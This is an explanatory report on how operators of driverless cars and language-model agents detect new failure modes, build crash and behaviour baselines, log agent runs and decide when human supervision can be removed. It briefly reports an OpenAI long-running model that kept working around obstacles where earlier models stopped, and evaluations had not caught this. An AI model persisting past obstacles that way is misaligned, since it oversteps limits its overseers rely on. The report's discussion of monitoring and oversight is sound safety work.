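# Detecting new kinds of failure in deployed autonomous systems, and deciding when they may run unsupervised

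## What a novel failure is, and why testing before deployment misses some

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Before release, developers test it against situations they have imagined or recorded. Once deployed, it encounters other situations, and sometimes it fails in a way that no test had shown. The operator then has to notice the failure, find its cause, keep it from recurring, and decide how much human supervision the system still needs.

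Most of the evidence on how operators detect new kinds of failure and decide when a system may run unsupervised comes from driverless cars and AI agents built on language models. Driverless cars have the longest public record. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was running 4,000 of them in 15 US cities by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. AI agents are newer and change faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent works in steps, and the full sequence of steps in one run (messages, reasoning, tool calls and results) is called its trajectory.

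### What supervision means

The simplest form of supervision in a car is a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. From March 2026 Uber offered rides in Las Vegas in Motional's self-driving cars with safety drivers. On 2 December the companies removed the safety drivers from rides within an area limited to downtown, certain pick-up points on the Strip and some shopping and entertainment sites.

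People remain involved after that step. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US operators in February 2026, describes remote staff who give approvals or clarifications when the driving system meets a confusing situation, while the system continues to drive. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 such staff were on duty at any time that February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Staff cannot watch every car at that ratio, so the cars operate unsupervised, meaning that no person watches each action and stands ready to intervene.

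With agents, the equivalent of the safety driver is a person who must approve each action. The agent displays the command it is about to run and waits for the person to allow or refuse it. Other arrangements are looser. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also worked. Some of the oversight they found happens before the agent starts, when developers set limits or plan the work with it. The rest is watching the run live and reviewing the result afterwards. Reviewing afterwards is a weak safeguard when the action cannot be undone, such as a payment or a change to a live database, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that it is not enough on its own if the irreversible outcome leaves an unacceptable risk.

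Users supervise more loosely as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on its coding agent, Claude Code, approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent.

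Users accepted 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so the true rate for careful professionals may well be higher. Even so, the supervision that an operator proposes to remove may have been catching very little, and the fair comparison for an unsupervised system is with what people actually caught.

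*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Few people in either field would object to that, but it is difficult to decide what counts as demonstrating reliability.

### Failures, scope, exposure

A failure occurs when a system does something that its operator or the law forbids, or doesn't do something that they require, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system fails, defined by both the behaviour and its cause. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus may have missed the extended stop arm, or it may have detected the arm and driven on anyway. These look the same to a bystander, but they are different failure modes and need different fixes. *STEAM &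 MoSAFE* (2023) describes how hazard analysts for cars first identify dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle, without regard to its causes.

Safety engineers distinguish both ideas from hazard and risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual technical definitions, in which a hazard is a source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this view, "safe" means free of unacceptable risk, and no real system is free of all risk.

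A system's operating scope is the set of places, conditions and tasks it is approved for. For vehicles, engineers call this the operational design domain. For a coding agent, it might be one repository and a list of permitted tools. The scope can shrink as well as grow. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo "temporarily restricted freeway operations" in November 2026 after a ban in California.

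Exposure is the amount of operation in which failures could have occurred, measured in miles, hours or tasks. A count of failures means little without it, and the unit has to fit the failure. If the failure is driving past a stopped school bus, the useful exposure is the number of stopped school buses the cars met, since most miles contain none. A baseline is the reference record against which an operator compares current behaviour or results, such as the crash rates of human drivers or the same system's record from the month before.

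### Three senses of "novel"

A failure mode is novel if it was not in the operator's catalogue or tests when it first occurred, but people use "novel" for quite different situations.

Sometimes the behaviour itself is new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built for long runs, that often kept trying to get past obstacles where earlier models had stopped. The company's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

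In other cases a familiar behaviour fails under new conditions. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and occasionally a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this procedure had worked in smaller outages. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. Waymo paused its service in the area.

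A software update can also create a failure. A clear public example is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's software already had features to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified its own car as an obstruction while it was waiting for a school bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. This explanation is Waymo's own, and the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, opened a separate inquiry to determine the probable cause.

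These senses overlap: OpenAI's unwanted behaviour was new and also arrived with a new model. Distinguishing them still helps an operator decide where to look. An operator who suspects an update compares one release with the next, and one who suspects new conditions looks at where and when the failures cluster. A behaviour that nobody has seen before offers neither clue, and someone has to recognise it as wrong without a description to match it against.

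### The unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 is a car safety standard for failures in which nothing has broken. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" and complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen name the two kinds of shortcoming that ISO 21448 addresses: incomplete requirements, and technical limits such as the finite range of a sensor. Either can stay harmless for years until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, makes the car behave dangerously.

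Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. That gives four classes.

| | No hazardous behaviour | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Situations that the system handles acceptably | Engineers modify the system or restrict its use, then test the result |
| Unknown | Situations that nobody has listed, and that would do no harm | Engineers search for these and estimate how likely they are |

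The lower right-hand cell is the one that matters for novel failures. Developers start looking for the scenarios in it before release. The standard recommends that they explore real-world scenarios and test fleets over long periods, according to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. When engineers find an unknown hazardous scenario, it becomes a known one, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains in its worked example of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The engineers can then change the system and test the change.

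Some scenarios will remain undiscovered at release. The developer has to argue that the risk left after this work, called the residual risk, is acceptably low. The standard also requires monitoring in the field, partly to check whether the estimate made at release was accurate, as Betschinske and colleagues note. Problems found in service go back to the start of the same process. Deployment therefore continues the search for unknown scenarios, with far more exposure than any test programme and with the public present, which is defensible only if the operator notices problems when they occur.

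Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of a class is the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Suppose engineers eliminate a thousand scenarios that each occur once in a billion miles. A single overlooked scenario that occurs once in 100,000 miles is ten times as frequent as all of those combined. A long list of repaired failures is therefore weak evidence that little danger remains.

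The class of unknown hazardous scenarios is also hard to measure. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. Software updates can also add scenarios to the class. By Waymo's account, the fault behind the school-bus recall did not exist before the August release, so that update added an unknown hazardous scenario while engineers were working to eliminate such scenarios.

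ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles. Its four classes can be applied to agents fairly easily, but the statistical testing is harder to apply. It depends on sampling the conditions that the system will meet, and agents work with websites, data and other people's software that keep changing.

### Why a fixed test suite is never complete

"No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI concluded. Some of the reasons are arithmetical.

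Testing can miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. Nolte and colleagues observe that automated vehicles operate in a practically open world, in which developers cannot foresee every scenario. Extreme caution does not solve this, because a car that stops whenever it is in doubt provides little transport. In February 2026, Waymo reported that its fleet was driving over four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a once-in-ten-million-mile situation about every two and a half weeks. A test programme of one million miles would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of encountering it.

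Components that each pass their own tests can still fail when they interact. In the school-bus case, the feature for not blocking buses did not cause the behaviour until the prediction method changed. Interactions between whole vehicles are even harder to reproduce, and testing with one car cannot reveal them. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, images from the San Francisco blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam could mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

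*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, whose failures often arise from the way planners, memory, tools, users and other agents work together. The survey also identifies difficulties that cars have in milder form. The same starting point can lead an agent along different trajectories, so it may pass a test once and fail it the next time. And a requirement such as "escalate appropriately" has no single correct output to test against.

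Tests can also miss failures because they are shorter than deployed runs. If each step of an agent's work has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, a ten-step test will show at least one about 1% of the time, and a thousand-step run about 63% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some can occur only after many earlier steps, which makes short tests even less informative. Runs have also been getting longer, so a test suite built around last year's runs may end before these failures appear. Anthropic reported that the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although most turns lasted under a minute or so.

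The last reason is that test results go out of date as conditions change. Road crews close lanes, for example, and in June 2026 Waymo reported a recall of 3,871 driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). An agent's own software also changes, as do the outside services it depends on, which their owners update without consulting the agent's operator. Researchers have given this problem comparatively little attention. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 dealt mainly with evaluating behaviour and 14 with whether a system's validity lasts over time.

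Testing is still necessary because it removes the failures that developers can foresee. To handle the others, an operator first needs a baseline for spotting departures and recordings detailed enough to compare with it. The operator can then detect a rising failure rate across the fleet or a single run going wrong. Next, someone must classify the failure as known or new and trace its cause, so that the operator can contain it and check the repair. The accumulated record becomes evidence about the current system only after these steps, and the operator uses that evidence to decide whether to extend the operating scope or withdraw the human supervisor.

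## Baselines: what a system's record is compared with

Operators compare a system's record with human performance on the same work, with the system's previous version, or with a profile of its successful runs.

Comparison with a human baseline shows whether the machine does the job more safely than the people it replaces. The comparison takes a long time because serious accidents are rare, and it reveals little about causes. A fleet can stay far below the human crash rate while one of its behaviours gets steadily worse.

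Comparing a system with its previous version can reveal failures introduced by an update. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded situations and look for differences. If they repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance variation, the remaining differences point to something they changed. The comparison will miss any fault that both versions share.

A profile of successful runs describes how long an ordinary run takes, which tools the agent uses and in what order, and how often it asks for help. Some detectors use such a profile to flag a single run while it is still going, which neither of the other baselines allows. But an unusual run may be good, and if someone wrongly recorded a failed run as a success, the same failure will look normal next time.

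### Building a human crash benchmark

The best-developed human baseline is the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo points out that a comparison needs only four numbers: crashes and miles driven for the driverless fleet, and the same for people. But it is hard to make the fleet's figures comparable with the human ones.

Researchers first match the human drivers' roads and vehicles to the system's. Waymo's staff take police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where its cars operate, keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways, where the cars have driven relatively little without a human driver. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) adds separate human crash rates for freeways, so that Waymo can compare its freeway driving too.

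Crash rates also differ between streets within one county. Robotaxis go where the customers are, which is often the dense part of a city, where people crash more often. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo drives there.

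The baseline also needs to use the same unit as the fleet's record. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so there are fewer crashes than crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's record counts its own vehicles that crashed, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

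People also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this. If police hear of 68% of injury crashes, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or about 47% higher. The correction uses national estimates, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

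The choice of severity level can greatly change the result. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, its cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 85% fewer crashes with an injury. Minor crashes are poorly recorded. Serious crashes matter more and are better recorded, but there are far fewer of them, which makes the estimates less certain.

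Some differences remain after these adjustments. Crash rates are higher late at night, for instance, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* suggests that Waymo's results might look less impressive next to new cars with modern driver assistance. To address this, Waymo cited an insurance study covering 25 million miles, which was still under peer review. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. Drunk and distracted driving is harder to remove from the average, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

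### Waymo's own figures

Waymo bases its published results on rider-only miles, which its vehicles drive without a human driver, either in the car or remote. According to Waymo, the total was 220.6 million at the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million at the end of June. The rates below cover all rider-only miles through June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

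| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction to June 2026 | Reduction to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 95% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which means three happened where about 58 were expected. The reduction is still far too large to be chance, but one or two more crashes would noticeably change the rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

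Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the estimated human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Most of the gap between 90% and 65% therefore comes from the difference between the human benchmarks.

### The IIHS study

Waymo chose the methods behind these figures, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo raises the human injury count to allow for unreported crashes. The IIHS researchers instead left the human count unchanged and removed driverless crashes that a person would not have reported.

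The researchers started with 1,692 records. Many were duplicates, because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each had to report the same Cruise crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened with a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

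The three authors read the written account of each of these crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the door. Two of the three had to agree on each decision. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and in 64 of those the Waymo vehicle had no human driver.

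Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so their rate was 64 divided by 50, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68% lower.

If the same cars drove another 50 million miles at the same underlying risk, they would probably not have exactly 64 crashes again, because chance affects any count of this size. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Under that model, a count of 64 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49.3 to 81.7 for the true average, or 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles. Even the top of that range is 60% below the human rate.

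The interval leaves out the uncertainty in the researchers' judgement, which matters more. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases. Without them the rate would be 0.50 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate. If the researchers had skipped the test and counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes among the 736, the rate would have been about 7.4, nearly double the human figure. That comparison would be unfair, since most of the extra crashes were trivial, but it shows that the result depends on the filter. There is some evidence that the researchers filtered sensibly, since company reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

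The results varied by city:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because it depends on only two crashes. It is 4% above the human rate in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and 3% above in the preprint, a difference due to rounding. The same Poisson calculation gives a range of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. With one fewer crash, the table would have shown Waymo 48% below human drivers.

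San Francisco is more puzzling, because 25 crashes is a reasonable number. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this, and the study's numbers fit. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crashes in police records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded, rather than because so few happen. The missing crashes would make the human rate look too low and Waymo's advantage too small.

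### Why the two sets of figures differ

The 68% from IIHS is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82% and 95% because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The rates behind those two percentages differ widely. IIHS reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo counts any alleged injury, whereas the IIHS researchers usually excluded cases in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Either approach is defensible if it is applied to both Waymo and human drivers. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49 would show a reduction of only 55%.

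Reporting and geography explain most of the difference in the human rates. In Phoenix, IIHS found 1.33 human injury crashes per million miles. Dividing by 0.68 to correct for unreported crashes gives 1.96, close to Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. Los Angeles matches nearly as well. In San Francisco, the same correction raises the rate from 1.27 to 1.87, still far below Waymo's 6.71. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. This difference probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, and it means that Waymo's result depends most heavily on the weighting in San Francisco.

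IIHS analysed the crashes independently, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports that the researchers read. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist of good practice for such studies. The agreement on injuries is good evidence that Waymo's statistical choices did not create the result, but it cannot rule out errors in the mileage or reports that both analyses used.

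### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Driverless cars often travel empty, with no occupants who could be injured in a crash. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Six of their crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. By a rough estimate from the IIHS numbers, there would have been about 29 crashes with injuries or unknown outcomes instead of 21 if empty cars had produced them as often as occupied ones. That would reduce Waymo's advantage on this measure from 75% to 66%, so empty cars explain some of the advantage but not most of it.

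Teoh and colleagues call the effect a statistical bias, but note that having fewer people at risk may be a real public benefit. That benefit could disappear if robotaxis add enough traffic. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft vehicles. On Waymo's figures, though, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. That calculation does not cover passengers who would otherwise have taken a train.

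Another concern is that driverless cars might stop unexpectedly, causing other drivers to run into them. Such crashes would look like the other driver's fault. Waymo says that its figures include these crashes regardless of fault, as does the human benchmark. Its advantage is still smallest in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. It reports 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

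The IIHS study separates rear-end crashes in which a car hit the vehicle in front from those in which it was hit from behind. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that figure is based on 13 crashes and its 95% interval just includes zero. So there is no sign that Waymo's cars get hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, and only weak evidence that they get hit less often.

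Waymo's analysis leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. It would therefore miss a case where a Waymo car brakes suddenly and causes a crash between two vehicles behind it. Crash rates also exclude failures that end without a collision. Streetsblog's examples include blocked emergency vehicles and bike lanes. The school-bus fault had led to citations but no known crashes, so a comparison with human crash rates alone would not have revealed it.

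### The crash-reporting order

Both analyses depend on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report a crash if automated driving was engaged within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA wrote the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, so at first companies had to report almost any physical contact. One company, for example, reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

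An amendment that took effect in June 2025 raised the property-damage threshold for reporting closer to the level at which people report crashes to the police. That makes comparison with human drivers easier, but a drop in reports after that date could simply reflect the new rule.

The biggest gap is mileage, because companies must report crashes but not how far their cars have driven. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but outsiders can't tell whether that was high for the distance driven. Crash descriptions are sometimes missing too. According to auto motor und sport's *Waymo vs. Mensch*, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxi service by early 2026 and often redacted the descriptions as confidential business information.

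IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His own institute's study supports this view, since it was published in July 2026, 19 months after the last crashes it covered, in December 2024. By the time it was published, Waymo had driven more than five times the mileage in the study. Three people also had to read hundreds of crash accounts, and that work increases as the fleet grows.

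In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location from every company, a single up-to-date record for each crash, and an end to the redaction of entire crash accounts. It proposed testing whether a researcher could download the latest data, run a program and get usable results. Waymo told Axios that it supports stronger reporting requirements (*Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026). Until other companies publish their mileage, researchers can compare only one US robotaxi operator with a human baseline.

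### When an update voids the baseline

A past record is evidence about the system that produced it. After an update, self-driving cars keep the same appearance and name, but the software that makes the decisions has changed. The miles driven by the old version are still some evidence about the new one, because most of the code and hardware carries over. They are the weakest evidence about the parts the engineers just changed, where a new fault is most likely to be.

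Waymo's public figures pool all its software versions. The company says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool versions in studies of technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall effect on road safety, but it makes the total a poor way to detect new problems. Suppose an update at the end of March 2026 had doubled the rate of injury crashes. After three months and another 50 million miles, Waymo's total would have shown a reduction of about 78% instead of 82%, a difference few readers would have noticed.

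The operator needs a baseline for each software version, but serious crashes are too rare to provide one. At four million miles a week and the crash rates in its June figures, Waymo's fleet would have two or three injury crashes a week and one serious-injury crash about every five months. Engineers may well release another version within that time. They have to compare more frequent events, such as hard braking or requests for remote help, and assume that those events have some connection with harm. They can also replay recorded situations through the old and new versions, or run both on the same streets at the same time so that a change in traffic affects both.

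Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately from its effect on crash rates. It evaluates each candidate against the company's acceptance criteria before release, then uses the crash record to check that evaluation process.

The human benchmark also changes. Between Waymo's March and June figures, the benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco fell from 7.25 to 6.71 per million miles. Waymo had extended its service across the Bay Area, and because the benchmark is adjusted to where its cars drive, more miles in quieter areas would lower it even if people drove no better. Changes in the underlying data or method may also have contributed. Waymo (2025) publishes earlier versions of the data and release notes that record such changes, so that outsiders can distinguish a change in the cars' performance from a change in the measurement.

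### Baselines for agents

There is no comparable human baseline for AI agents in general. This is partly because the crash benchmark depends on a shared unit of exposure, a way to match conditions, and an official record of human failures, and there is no agreed version of any of these for agents.

Driving records can be compared per mile, because a mile is the same unit whoever drives it. For an agent, the operator could count tasks, steps, hours or money spent, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an agent makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each, or 1% per task and 0.02% per step. A new version also makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 tasks but needs only 25 steps per task. Its error rate per step has doubled, although its rate per task is unchanged and users are no worse off. Tasks seem the more sensible unit here, but they vary from renaming a file to rebuilding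 a database.

That variety also makes it hard to match an agent's work with comparable human work. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but people tend to give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. They also hand over harder tasks as their trust grows, so an agent's error rate might rise only because its work has become harder.

Human errors at work mostly go unrecorded. Police never hear about a large share of road crashes, even though the law often requires a report, so researchers have to correct for the missing ones. When an office worker sends a file to the wrong person and quietly asks for it back, there is usually no record on which to base such a correction. An agent's errors may be in its logs, so comparing only known errors would make people look better than they are relative to the agent.

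An operator can still build a human baseline for one narrow job by giving people and the agent the same tasks and grading both the same way. Another option is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands produced a human baseline for one part of supervision because the researchers knew exactly how many commands there were to catch. Such experiments measure people who know they are being tested, on tasks that someone else selected.

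For everyday monitoring, the remaining baseline is the agent's own history, which an update can quickly make outdated. A new model may take more steps, choose different tools or ask for help less often while doing the work equally well. A profile built on the old model would then flag many normal runs. Monitoring can also miss a real problem. If the new model tends to work around obstacles where the old one stopped, as OpenAI saw with its long-running model, more of its runs may succeed, and an operator who tracks only completed tasks would record an improvement.

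A model provider, the owner of a website or the maker of a connected tool can also change what a normal run looks like, without any action by the operator. The operator can respond by running a fixed set of reference tasks on the old and new configurations, several times on each because an agent can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. The operator can then adjust the profile before relying on it again. This requires knowing which model, instructions and tools produced each run in the old record.

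## What operators record and who reviews it

Driverless cars and AI agents generate far more data than people can read, so an operator has to decide what to keep and how to get the important parts to someone with the authority to act.

### From the street to the safety board

A driverless car may approach a street that the police have just closed. The car logs data from its lidar, radar, cameras, motion sensors and microphones, and engineers can later replay the log in simulation with different software. The driving software raises the first alarm by contacting remote staff when it recognises an unexpected situation. According to Waymo (2020), the staff may tell the car to pull over and stop.

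An event that raises a safety concern enters Waymo's Field Safety Program, along with reports from employees, riders, the public and suppliers. On-call engineers review urgent cases day and night and can stop all or part of the fleet, even before anyone knows the cause. A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams examines incoming reports and decides whether to act. Issues that need senior management go to a Safety Board of executives. Waymo described this arrangement when its cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a driver, so the details have probably changed.

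The software automatically requests help only when it detects a difficulty. In the school-bus failure, it misjudged the situation and drove on, and an error like that may trigger no request. Someone outside the car, such as a police officer writing a citation, may be the first to notice. Once engineers know what to look for, they can search old logs for other instances, so it's worth keeping some logs of trips that seemed uneventful.

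### The same path for an agent

Suppose a company tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes the records of 40 customers who merely share a name with someone else. The software that runs the agent writes each step to a log. An automated monitor examines the run and may flag the deletions. Reviewers read the flagged runs and a sample of the rest. If they find the error, they pass it to an incident owner, who can stop the agent, have the records restored and decide when the agent may resume.

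Many organisations have not settled who that owner is. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff, and 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*). Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop, calling an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers would see a performance fault and the security team would see something like an attack, so each might open a separate investigation.

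### What an agent's log must hold

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the agent's trajectory. Explaining them also requires knowing the conditions at the start of the run. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has the operator record the agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and configuration at that point.

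For the deleted customers, an investigator would need the following records.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including standing ones and any documents the agent read | Whether anyone asked for the deletions |
| Versions of the model, tools and settings | Whether the failure began with an update |
| Permissions at the time | Why the agent was able to delete customers |
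| Each call to a model or tool, with its result | Whether the search tool returned bad matches or the agent misread good ones |
| Human approvals and interventions | Whether a person allowed the deletions, and on what information |
| Changes to outside systems, with the earlier values | Which records to restore |

Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* adds that operators should track who or what relied on a change after it was made. For example, if customer records are deleted and the billing system then closes those customers' accounts, restoring the records will not reopen the accounts.

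Logs need to record which earlier steps led to each action, as well as the order of events, because an early mistake can cause damage many steps later. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes logs that do this. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a standard structure for them, which would make it easier to compare runs from different systems.

Even a complete record of a run may not let engineers reproduce it, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Huo and colleagues point out that engineers need to control, replay or at least log those random elements, and that current testing frameworks give them little help. When replaying a run, engineers can feed saved tool results back to the agent even if the original website or database has changed.

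Keeping these records is expensive. Splunk's survey found that 57% of organisations spent more on monitoring than on the infrastructure it covered, as Help Net Security reported. Detailed logs also contain information about customers and employees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that an exhaustive log can collect more personal data than a dispute requires and still make no sense to the person affected.

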